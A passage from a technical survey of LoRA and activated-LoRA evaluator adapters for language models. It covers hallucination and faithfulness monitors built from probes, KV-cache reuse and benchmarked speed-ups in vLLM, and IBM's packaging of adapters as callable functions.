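The paper's conclusion mentions hallucination detection among the uses of activated adapters, but neither its results nor its appendix includes a faithfulness adapter. IBM's own descriptions of its checkers from this period don't include an activated faithfulness adapter either. The *LoRA Adapter for Hallucination Detection in RAG outputs* is an ordinary adapter for Granite 3.2, as its title indicates. The *Granite Guardian Library*, for the later Granite 4.0 Micro, describes four other checkers as LoRA adapters. One of them can judge RAG answers and another checks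 factual accuracy.

The closest published substitute is answerability, which also requires comparing a short text with a set of documents. The activated adapter did at least as well on it as the ordinary one. But giving one yes-or-no verdict on a question is simpler than scoring every sentence of an answer. A faithfulness adapter might have to find different evidence for ten sentences, using only the keys and values that the base model computed while reading the passages and writing the answer. A limit on the queries would be most likely to matter here. However, the base model usually draws on the relevant passage to write a supported sentence, so its stored states may already connect the two. Training both versions on the same labels and testing them on RAGTruth would settle the question with fairly little effort.

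### Masked training outside IBM

Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) used nearly the same training method for a very different purpose. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, they added an adapter to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters so that the models could reason through hard problems on a phone. A small classifier determines from the prompt's final-layer states whether the question needs the adapter. By then the base model has already processed the prompt, and processing it again would be slow on a phone. During training, the team therefore switched the adapter off for the prompt and on for the response.

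They report that this masking caused no drop in reasoning accuracy, but they don't give separate scores for masked and ordinary training. If this is right, the method works not only for one-digit verdicts but also for responses that can run to thousands of tokens. The result is less informative about low ranks, because the main adapters had a rank of 128 and a long response gives an adapter many more tokens to work with than an evaluator has.

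The same paper includes an evaluator that reuses the cache without any adapter. After each response, the software adds a short question asking whether the solution is correct. A single linear layer converts the model's state at the last token into a score between 0 and 1. Bondarenko and colleagues trained this layer on about 7,300 maths problems with 16 graded responses each. They used the scores to weight a vote among several responses to each problem. With two responses per problem, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 70.0% for a simple vote to 72.7%. With eight, the gain was only 0.7 points, from 77.5% to 78.2%.

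This evaluator is a probe, much like the one used to train IBM's certainty adapter. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the whole cache remains valid and only the added question needs processing. Cache reuse alone is therefore not a reason to prefer an activated adapter to a probe. The adapter's advantages are that it can change how the model processes the request and returns its verdict as ordinary text.

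### Where a fine-tuned behaviour is stored

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested whether an ordinary LoRA works just as well on the base model's cache, which would make masked training largely unnecessary. Their aim was to understand fine-tuning, not to build evaluators. They trained ordinary LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then swapped the caches of the fine-tuned and base models. The fine-tuned model generated its response from the base model's cache of the prompt, which is how an activated adapter runs, and the base model generated its response from the fine-tuned model's cache.

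The outcome depended on the type of task. Some adapters taught a convention, such as always answering in German or refusing every request. At the standard learning rate, these behaviours mostly disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, and the base model mostly adopted them when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. The adapter had evidently encoded the behaviour in the prompt's keys and values. Other adapters taught a skill, such as extracting a record from text in JSON format or converting Georgian words to phonetic symbols. These skills mostly survived when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, and mostly failed to transfer to the base model.

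An evaluator follows a convention when it writes a digit from 0 to 9 after a marker, but judging whether the digit should be a 3 or an 8 is closer to a skill. None of the 12 tasks was an evaluation task, so the experiment doesn't show how well an ordinary certainty adapter would work on a borrowed cache, only that a developer can't assume it would. Loos and Eberle also cite a 2026 study by Rajput in which ordinary adapters for question answering and maths lost only a few points on a borrowed cache, which fits their own result for skills.

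Masked training avoids the problem by preventing the adapter from storing anything in the prompt. Some results suggest that an adapter can learn even a convention under this restriction. In the German task on Qwen2.5, adapters trained at the standard learning rate of 0.00001 no longer responded in German when they used the base model's cache. With a learning rate 10 times higher, 64% of responses were still in German, and at 20 times higher, 86% were. Rank also mattered, but only at a higher learning rate. At five times the standard rate, 10–17% of responses were still in German for ranks up to 8, 47% for rank 128 and 65% for rank 512. This is consistent with the view that an adapter needs more capacity when it can't rely on changes to earlier tokens, although these adapters were trained without a mask.

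Loos and Eberle then exchanged the cache one token at a time to see which positions mattered. Most of the effect came from a few tokens, mainly in the system prompt and the chat template, including the last token before the response. These tokens were the same in every training example. An invocation sequence is also always the same, and it comes just before the verdict. An activated adapter may therefore use it to store what it would otherwise have written into the prompt, but nobody has yet examined an adapter's internals to check.

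In a further test, Loos and Eberle also replaced the keys and values of the tokens that the fine-tuned model had written, so that it never used its own. On one skill, turning English requests into a nested formal notation, between 17% and 41% of responses then repeated endlessly. An activated adapter avoids this risk because it uses the base model's cache only up to the invocation sequence and its own entries after that.

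## Flagging false claims while the answer is being written, 2025

An activated adapter can't change the answer, because it starts only after the last word. If the shop's assistant displays its text as it writes, the customer will have read the limescale claim before the adapter starts. A monitor that runs during generation scores each token as it appears, so software can highlight doubtful words at once, stop and reply "I don't know", or go back and try again.

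Scores for single tokens also show which parts of an answer are unsupported. *BALTO* (2026) found that unsupported tokens made up, on average, only 2.77% of an 8-billion-parameter model's response to a finance question. Such scores can be produced without a live monitor, however. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) scores every token against the supplied documents, but it needs the finished answer because it smooths each score using later tokens.

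Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a live monitor from a probe and a LoRA adapter. It looks for factually false statements rather than statements unsupported by supplied documents, so it should not flag the limescale claim if that claim is true.

### Labelling long answers with web search

Obeso and colleagues needed long answers with many invented details. They took the 2,280 factual prompts from LongFact, an existing set, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on specialised topics, well-known people, research literature and court cases. They also told the models to give as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers probably contain more errors than ordinary ones.

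Claude Sonnet 4 then copied out the names, places, dates, quantities and citations in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Each detail had to be right in context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counted as an error. The team treated details with either of the last two labels as false, so a true but obscure detail could count against the model.

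The copied words match the answer exactly, so the labels can be applied to individual tokens. Every token in a false detail gets a 1 and all others get a 0. If the assistant writes "The warranty lasts 36 months" and the true term is 24 months, the tokens of "36 months" get a 1. Many errors are harder to locate because they assert a false relation between real things, such as a claim that a real senator blocked a real treaty. The labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase for these errors, but the method doesn't capture them reliably.

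Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 errors inserted into reworded Wikipedia text, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The same procedure produced both the training and test labels, so a detector can also score well by learning the labelling model's mistakes.

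### A probe, then an adapter beneath it

The simplest version of the monitor is a linear probe on the frozen base model. For token *i* it computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here *hᵢ* is the token's internal state about 95% of the way through the layers, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The base model computes *hᵢ* anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that its probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for generation.

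Training uses cross-entropy (CE), the same yes-or-no loss that Kadavath and colleagues used, in two forms:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)

The left-hand sum covers all tokens, with a weight *aᵢ* of 10 for tokens inside a labelled detail and 1 for the rest. The right-hand sum covers the labelled details *s* and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so the loss should not penalise the probe for a low score on "born". Training gradually raises ω from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from individual tokens to whole details. In testing, a detail's score is also its highest token score.

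The stronger version adds LoRA adapters to every layer below the probe and trains the adapters and probe together. The adapters can then change the model's internal states to make errors easier for the probe to detect. Training this version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took less than two hours on one H100 processor.

### Comparison with semantic entropy

Obeso and colleagues compared their monitor with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. To score a detail in a long answer, they had the model write ten continuations from the point just before it. GPT-4.1 put two continuations in the same group if each implied the other. With *p(c)* as the share of continuations in group *c*, the score is

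H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If seven continuations give the warranty as "24 months" or "two years" and three give "12 months", the entropy H is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. If all ten agree, H is 0. Differences in wording no longer affect H, but each detail needs ten extra generations.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems. Neither was in the training data.

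| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
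| MATH | 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, most of the improvement over semantic entropy comes from the probe, and the adapter adds about 0.04. When the threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported details in LongFact, the adapter version finds 68% of the false details for the smaller model and 72% for the larger. An answer with 50 supported details would get about five false alarms, which is a lot for a customer to ignore.

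The lead over sampling-based detectors may be smaller with other methods. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* found that probes only matched multi-sample detectors on long answers, though they used up to 100 times less computation.

Obeso and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a sentence in their answer contained a hallucination. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training a LoRA adapter to give the yes-or-no reply barely helped. This is surprising because Kapoor and colleagues got their best results on open-ended exam questions with nearly the same method. The length of the answers may explain the difference, although Obeso and colleagues say that other prompts or training data might have worked better. An adapter that writes a verdict after a short answer may therefore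 not work on individual sentences of a long one.

### Short answers, mathematics and other models

On short answers, a linear probe trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on short answers. On long answers, the probe trained on short answers trailed the one trained on long answers by about 0.10. This is unfortunate for developers because short answers are much cheaper to label. The short-answer test was also fairly easy, because it kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

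On MATH, each response's score was its highest token score, and the label recorded only whether the final answer was right. The result shows that the monitor can predict wrong answers in an unfamiliar subject, but not that it can find the step that went wrong.

For short answers, the model's own output probabilities can be as useful as a probe. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama on TriviaQA, the uncertainty of the next-token distribution scored 0.938, better than the linear probe's 0.918. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found that output confidence matched or beat probes in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters.

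The adapters also worked on text from other models. Across five models, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for a model's own answers, and larger models made better detectors. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that a checker needn't be the model that wrote the answer, although the checking model then has to process the text in a separate pass. All five models answered the same prompts, and their answers were labelled by the same procedure. A change of dataset can be harder to handle, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which probes became much less accurate on new data.

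### What the adapter does to the text

A linear probe leaves the base model's answer exactly as it was. An adapter that is active during generation changes the states from which the model predicts its next token, so it can change the answer too. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · KL

The team then measured the effects on Llama 3.1 8B. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted and original models' next-token probabilities, averaged over tokens. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original model's.

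| Set-up | KL | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe only | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapter, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The set-up in the third row uses a little ordinary language-model training instead of the KL penalty. The adapter's main results come from this set-up, which made the answers clearly worse. The KL penalty prevented nearly all of this damage and lowered AUROC by only 0.004, so the detection results would have been only slightly worse with it. The 52.8% win rate probably isn't a real improvement. The win rate was 46.3% at λ = 0.9999, where the adapter should change the model least, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

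The AUROC figures come from text the original model wrote, not from answers written with the adapter switched on. This should matter little with a KL as low as 0.005, but with a weaker penalty the adapted model may make different mistakes from those in the test.

Some lightly penalised adapters made the model more cautious. In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama named the wrong referee but immediately added that it couldn't confirm the name. This happened only with the probe at the final layer, and the team presents it as anecdotal evidence.

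To keep the original text unchanged, an operator could generate the answer with the base model and run the adapted model alongside it, but this would require a second pass over every token. If the adapted model generates the answer instead, the cache holds that model's keys and values. The proof that an activated adapter can reuse the cache without loss assumes that the base model produced the entries, so it would not apply to a certainty check after the answer.

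Using a more powerful probe avoids the problem. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network on a frozen model. On LongFact answers, AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%.

### Stopping or correcting the answer

Obeso and colleagues tested the monitor as a stopping rule on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replied that the model didn't know. This cut the share of questions Llama 3.3 70B attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from about 21 to just under 10, and wrong answers fell from about 55 to just under 10. The team considers the loss of correct answers too large for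 practical use. A shop that can pass unanswered questions to its staff might accept that loss.

Correcting the error keeps more of the answer, but the software has to replace the right part. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once a model has named the wrong person, adjusting the probabilities of later words may only produce a fluent sentence about that person. Shifting the model's internal states along a direction found by a probe doesn't seem to help either. *Detection Without Correction* reports that this failed in all seven models tested.

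In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had the model revise its own claims. Their system, built on Gemma 3 12B, uses one probe to find the start and end of each factual claim and another to score how likely the claim is to be false. When the score is high, the system prompts the model in a side conversation to keep, retract or correct the claim, then inserts the result before the answer continues. The team also used reinforcement learning to train the model to write better corrections.

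False claims fell by 58%. Of this drop, 35 percentage points came from fewer errors in the text after an inserted correction, 13 from the corrections themselves and 10 from the training. In live use, 85% of the monitor's flags were right, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. Answers with inserted corrections averaged 59.1 claims instead of 63.6. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down.

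### Support in supplied documents during generation

Faithfulness monitors predate the system of Obeso and colleagues. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to find unsupported spans in three tasks based on supplied text, but the probes worked poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored each sentence for faithfulness during generation, using signals such as token probabilities and the influence of the retrieved passages. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.85 across six tasks, and using it to choose among possible continuations improved faithfulness by more than 10%.

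In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained an adapter to flag false claims as a model writes its answer. A small network at the model's middle layer scores every token. The rank-32 LoRA adapter learns from two losses on the same model-written responses, one for predicting the next token and one for detecting unsupported tokens. The questions concern facts newer than the training data of the models that answered them. Half the prompts contain the passage with the answer, and the other half contain only similar passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported words in the responses.

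Ridder and colleagues also tested the adapter of Obeso and colleagues on questions with supplied documents. The upper three rows give AUROC for tokens and the lower two for whole answers:

| Test | Adapter trained on truth | Adapter trained on support |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.701 | 0.903 |
| RAGognizer's own test set | 0.700 | 0.933 |
| HDM-Bench | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Passage contradicts what the model learned | 0.851 | 0.938 |
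| No passage | 0.723 | 0.693 |

The adapter trained on support labels does much better than the one trained on truth labels on RAGTruth, which wasn't in its training data, and when a passage contradicts the model's knowledge. Without a passage, the adapter trained on truth labels is slightly ahead. The two adapters also have different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, support labels are the better choice for catching claims that a source doesn't support.

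Ridder and colleagues let the adapter change the text on purpose. The share of answers with unsupported content fell from 57.0% to 13.3% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 5.6% to 3.6% for the newer Qwen3-4B. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, without the detection loss, reduced Llama's share only to 43.8%. With the adapter, Llama declined 45% of questions instead of 23%, close to the ideal of 50% for this test. It also made fewer errors when the passages did contain the answer. The team didn't check whether the adapter harmed the models' other abilities, so an operator would have to test the result as a new answering model.

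In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how quickly detectors react, which AUROC doesn't show, by counting the tokens between the start of the first unsupported span and the alarm on 2,700 RAGTruth answers. The detectors used token probabilities, text statistics and entailment scores instead of internal states. With one false alarm per 100 supported tokens, a recurrent network caught 24% of the faulty answers, on average 11.5 tokens after the error began. Unsupported spans average about 11 tokens, so the reader would usually have seen the whole claim before the alarm. At that false-alarm rate, a fully supported answer of 120 tokens would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm if alarms were independent.

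Reading the model's internal states may allow faster alarms. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a delay of about 1.2 tokens after a factual error begins, but unlike Itkin, it doesn't hold the false-alarm rate at a set level, so the two delays aren't comparable. A shop wouldn't need such fast alarms if it held back each sentence until the monitor had scored all of it. The customer would wait slightly longer for the text, but the software could remove the limescale sentence before anyone read it.

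## Serving several evaluators beside one model, 2025 to 2026

The base model and an activated adapter compute identical keys and values up to the activation point, but this saves time only if the server reuses the stored copy. Server software normally keeps each adapter's cache separate because ordinary LoRA requires it. Allison Li and colleagues at MIT and IBM (December 2025) describe a version of the serving program vLLM that shares the cache, in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*.

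### One request and its evaluators

Suppose the shop's instructions, the passages and the kettle question total 1,600 tokens. vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of a fixed number of tokens. With 16 tokens per block, prefill fills 100 blocks. The base model then writes a 40-token answer, which fills two more blocks and half of a third.

The shop's software now sends two requests at once. The first contains the conversation and the certainty adapter's four-token invocation sequence. vLLM finds the 102 full blocks in its cache, so it processes only the last 8 tokens of the answer and the 4 new ones before the adapter writes its digit. The second request goes to a faithfulness adapter, also an activated one in this example. The sentence tags change the answer, so this request matches only the 100 blocks that precede the answer. vLLM processes the tagged answer and the instruction, perhaps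 120 tokens, and the adapter writes its ranges.

Both requests use the same stored blocks. A conversation's blocks can be anywhere in memory, so each request needs only a list of their locations. vLLM counts the requests using each block so that it doesn't free a block still in use. Ordinary LoRA adapters would each have processed all 1,640 tokens and stored their own copy of the results.

### How vLLM finds a reusable block

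vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of the program's documentation, explains how the lookup works. vLLM computes a hash for every full block. A hash is a short code that in practice differs whenever the underlying data differ. For block *n* it is

hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁, tokens in block n, extra values)

When a request arrives, vLLM hashes its tokens block by block and reuses stored blocks up to the first one that doesn't match. Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so a match on block 100 means the first 100 blocks all contain the same tokens. One changed word near the start of a conversation therefore changes every later hash.

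The extra values normally include the adapter's ID, so the same text has different hashes for the base model and for an adapter. This is correct for ordinary LoRA. For activated adapters, Li and colleagues leave the ID out of the hash for blocks before the invocation sequence, so these hashes match the base model's. The hashes for blocks with adapted tokens still include the ID, which prevents the base model from using an adapter's entries.

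tdoublep (2025), in *[Model] Activated LoRA*, proposes adding this feature to vLLM and gives a small example with IBM's certainty adapter. Granite answered the question "What is MIT?" in a few sentences. The certainty request that followed had 139 tokens, and 128 of them, or eight blocks of 16, came from the cache. The other 11 were the end of the conversation and the invocation sequence. The adapter wrote "85.75%", although its training targets had no decimals. IBM's sample code would read only the 8 and report 85%.

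Sharing a cache between customers is a privacy risk because an unusually fast response can reveal that someone else has already sent the same text. An operator can prevent this by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the hash of the first block. The evaluator's request then needs the same salt as the original conversation to reuse its cached blocks.

### Different starting points in one batch

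A server processes many requests together in a batch. At any moment the base model may be answering one customer while a certainty adapter starts at token 1,641 of another conversation and an answerability adapter at token 900 of a third. For each request, Li and colleagues' software searches the prompt for the adapter's invocation sequence and records where it begins. It then builds a mask *m* with one entry per token in the batch, 1 before activation and 0 afterwards. When the model computes queries, keys and values, it combines two results:

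output = m · base output + (1 − m) · adapted output

The mask matters when the cache ends before the invocation sequence. In the kettle example, the last 8 tokens of the answer did not fill a block, so vLLM has to process them again, and the mask ensures that it uses the base model's weights.

The mask and the shared hashes also allow an answerability adapter to run first and the base model to reuse the blocks that the adapter filled from the passages. Li and colleagues timed this order with 256 tokens from the adapter followed by 16 from the base model, and found the same speed-ups as when the evaluator ran second. A check before generation therefore adds little processing beyond its own few tokens, because the base model would have to process the passages anyway.

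vLLM's maintainers did not adopt the feature. One of them replied to tdoublep that the project could probably support only commonly used variants of LoRA, and the proposal closed in February 2026. Operators need either a modified copy of vLLM or IBM's *Granite Switch*, a package that builds the adapters and the switching into a single model. The developers of llama.cpp, another program for running language models, did accept the method: Goodhart, in *aLoRA Support*, added code that reads an adapter's invocation sequence from its file.

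### Measured speed

Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. The base model wrote 256 tokens, then one or five evaluators wrote 16 tokens each. Activated adapters finished their evaluations about two to seven times as fast as ordinary adapters with 250-token prompts, and up to 35 times as fast with longer prompts.

The whole pipeline sped up less because the base model still takes just as long to write the answer. Suppose the answer takes 10 seconds and an ordinary evaluation takes 5. Making the evaluation 20 times as fast cuts the total from 15 seconds to 10.25, less than a 1.5-fold improvement. With five such evaluations, which ordinarily take 25 seconds in all, the total falls from 35 seconds to 11.25, about a threefold improvement.

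Li and colleagues tested larger models: Granite 3.2 8B on one H100 processor, Llama 3.3 70B on four, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, on eight. The answer again had 256 tokens and the evaluation 16. The table gives the largest speed-ups, which came with long prompts of up to about 65,000 tokens:

| Part of the evaluation | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Prefill | 45-fold |
| Waiting and prefill (time to first token) | over 100-fold |
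| Writing the 16 tokens | 21-fold |
| Whole evaluation | 58-fold |

Li and colleagues call the last figure "end-to-end", but it covers only the evaluation request, not the time the base model took to answer. Greenewald and colleagues' end-to-end figures include that time.

The speed-up for the whole evaluation was larger than for prefill or writing alone because conversations using ordinary adapters also spent a long time waiting. The team sent as many conversations at once as the cache could hold at the longest prompt length, which by their formula is about 13 for Mistral Large 2 and 5 for Granite. With ordinary adapters, each conversation needs a full prefill of some 65,000 tokens, so the later ones queue. Activated adapters need only a few new tokens per conversation, so the server can start them all almost immediately. Queues for ordinary adapters appeared with prompts as short as 512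 tokens. A single user on an idle server would save only the prefill time, since there would be no queue. Mistral Large 2 had the largest speed-up and the largest batch, so its lead may be partly due to the longer queue.

The 21-fold generation speedup is surprising, since both kinds of adapter generate the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that reuse leaves the cache better arranged in memory. vLLM also mixes long prefills with generation for other requests, so an ordinary adapter's output probably slows down while other requests are still in prefill.

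With 1,024-token prompts, 84% of the activated evaluator's input came from the cache, compared with 0% for the ordinary one. The paper doesn't explain why the share wasn't even higher, given that the base model had already processed nearly all of that input.

In another test, five evaluators ran in parallel, and the base model then received the conversation with all five verdicts. Activated adapters sped up the evaluation step as much as they had with one evaluator, because each saves the same amount of prefill. The ordinary adapters caused a queue that also delayed the base model's second turn. Slow evaluators can therefore delay responses to users whose answers are not being evaluated.

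### When the cache overflows

All these savings depend on the conversation still being in memory when the evaluator starts. Granite's cache in these tests held 351,104 tokens, enough for about 660 conversations of 528 tokens but only about 35 of 10,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues simulated a busy server by sending 500 requests at random intervals. With 256-token prompts, the speed-up grew as requests arrived faster, then levelled off. With longer conversations, the speed-up rose more steeply at first but fell once the cache was full, because vLLM had overwritten blocks that the evaluators needed. This happened at lower arrival rates when the conversations were longer. Without cached blocks to reuse, an activated adapter has to process the whole conversation, as an ordinary adapter does.

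vLLM keeps the blocks of a finished request until it needs the space, then overwrites the least recently used ones first. Within a conversation it starts from the end. This order suits evaluators, since a block is useful only if all the blocks before it are still there. A shop should run its checks straight after each answer, because a nightly check of the day's conversations would find few of them in memory. If the shop uses several servers, it also has to send each check to the server that wrote the answer.

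### Trained adapters and other baselines

Both teams used adapters with random weights and random prompts, which is reasonable for timing because the values in a matrix don't affect how long a multiplication takes. Greenewald and colleagues gave the ordinary adapters a lower rank, 8 instead of 32, which should slightly favour them, and found that it made very little difference. But fixing every verdict at 16 tokens does affect the result. The certainty adapter outputs fewer tokens than that, and a faithfulness adapter that scores ten sentences outputs far more, so the faithfulness adapter's speed-up would be smaller.

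Random prompts also put ordinary adapters at a disadvantage. In a real chat, an ordinary certainty adapter that checked the first answer has its own cached copy of the first turn, which vLLM can reuse when the adapter checks the second answer. The 0% in Li and colleagues' test applies to conversations the adapter has never processed.

A demonstration by IBM comes closer to normal use. It ran trained activated and ordinary adapters through the same RAG pipeline on the same hardware. In the published snapshot, the activated version took 73% of its input from the cache, and the ordinary version took 7%. The average time to first token was 0.64 seconds for the activated version and 2.08 seconds for the ordinary one, about a threefold difference. The activated version had finished 10 of 16 questions, and the ordinary one had finished 1. This is a single run chosen by the developer, but a threefold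 difference is probably a better guide than a hundredfold one for an organization with short documents.

Neither team timed the base model with a written instruction at the end of the conversation. This setup should be about as fast as an activated adapter because it can reuse the same blocks.

An operator could also run an ordinary LoRA adapter on the base model's cache and accept some loss of quality. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) measured that loss with two adapters for Qwen3-1.7B, one for maths problems and one for answering questions from supplied passages. Each adapter processed only the last token of the prompt and used the base model's cache for the rest. Maths scores are the percentage of correct answers, and question-answering scores are word overlap with the reference answer (F1).

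| Task | Prompt length in tokens | Adapter's own cache | Base model's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | about 655 | 54.4 | 49.8 |
| Questions | 700 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Questions | 2,000 | 69.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions | 8,000 | 72.5 | 67.9 |

At 8,000 tokens, the first token appeared after 30 milliseconds instead of 486, a 16-fold speedup that required no special training. The loss in accuracy varied between runs. A second maths adapter, trained from a different random start, lost only 0.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the longest prompts just includes zero. Neither task is an evaluation task, but an operator who already has a good ordinary evaluator could test it on the reused cache before training a new one, using graded answers to check whether it stays calibrated.

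Rajput's memory results show why the server software matters as much as the adapter. At 8,000 tokens, two adapters sharing one base cache needed only 12% less memory than two with their own caches, because the software copied the shared part for each adapter. vLLM's blocks avoid these copies. Rajput also had each adapter reuse its own cache, which should change nothing, but 3 of 120 maths results differed, possibly because of rounding. The proof for activated adapters also assumes exact arithmetic, so a certainty score on the border between two digits could occasionally change when the server reuses a cache.

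### Adapters in the last layer only

*LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cache valid by restricting where the adapter sits in the model, rather than the point in the text where it starts. The method is designed for an adapter that changes during a conversation, for example as an agent learns from its work. After an update, the cache still contains entries from the old version, and the usual remedy is to process the whole history again.

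Huang and colleagues put the adapter only in the model's last layer. The lower layers then compute the same thing under every version, so their cached entries stay valid. In the last layer, the key for an earlier token with input *u* is, leaving out a bias and the encoding of the token's position,

k = Wu + s · B(Au)

where *s* is a fixed scale. Values have the same form. The team fixes *A* for keys and values and lets only *B* change. The server stores *Wu* and *Au* for every token, and *Au* is short, with 32 numbers in the tests. When a new *B* arrives, the server multiplies it by the stored *Au* and adds the result to *Wu*. It then runs the last layer once, for the newest token, to get the next prediction. Huang and colleagues prove that in exact arithmetic this gives the same predictions as processing the full history with the new adapter.

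On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, updating 32 conversations of about 8,000 tokens each took 66 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds, making it 69 times as fast. For a single conversation, updating was 51 times as fast at 32,700 tokens and 2.4 times as fast at 2,048. Storing the extra numbers and keeping versions consistent slowed normal writing by about 4.8%, so the method saves time overall only when updates are frequent. The total time for updates and writing fell by 16% with an update every 32 tokens and by 4% with one every 128. Huang and colleagues estimate that the advantage disappears when updates are about 600 tokens apart.

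The same algebra could serve evaluators, though the team didn't test this. Setting *B* and the last layer's other adapters to zero gives the base model, so a server that had stored *Au* could convert the base model's cache into an evaluator's without processing the conversation again. Such an evaluator could change the last layer's keys and values for the passages and the answer, which an activated adapter can't do, but it would have to work with what the unmodified lower layers had computed. That may be enough for a certainty score, since probes on last-layer states already give useful ones, but matching ten sentences to several passages probably takes more than one layer. Huang and colleagues used random updates in their tests and did not measure whether an adapter restricted this way can learn a task well.

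## Adapters packaged as functions and combined in pipelines, 2025 to 2026

Besides running several evaluators on one server, a developer has to put each conversation into the format an adapter expects, read its output and decide what to do with the result. The sentence tags, role names and JSON objects differ between adapters and can change with a new version. IBM hides these details behind functions, as an ordinary software library does.

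Danilevsky and colleagues call such a function an intrinsic, a term they took from compilers. A programmer calls a compiler intrinsic by name, and the compiler turns it into whatever instructions suit the processor. In the same way, an intrinsic for a language model has a stable name, input and output, while the method behind it can change. IBM implements its intrinsics as adapters but could instead train the capability into the base model. In its 2026 releases, IBM uses the term "adapter function" for a LoRA adapter trained to a fixed input and output. The first library had five functions:

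| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Conversation ending with a question | The question in a form that makes sense alone |
| Answerability | Conversation and passages | Answerable or unanswerable |
| Certainty | Question, optionally with passages and answer | Percentage |
| Faithfulness | Passages and answer | A range for each sentence |
| Citations | Passages and answer | Passage sentences that support each answer sentence |

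IBM's *Intrinsics for Answerability Classification*, a model card for later versions of one of these functions, shows how the replacement works. The sample code calls "answerability", and a developer can switch base models by changing one line. A configuration file specifies how to build the prompt and convert the reply into a likelihood score. The card covers adapters for Granite 3.3 with 2 and 8 billion parameters and for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS with 20 billion. On MT-RAG, the set of conversations with retrieved documents, the adapters raised accuracy from 62.4%, 64.5% and 70.7% to 90.4%, 90.6% and 90.8%, respectively. Activated versions were about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary ones on all three models.

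By these figures, a developer could replace the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller one and lose almost no performance, but a test of the adapters inside a pipeline produced different results.

### Query rewriting and answerability together

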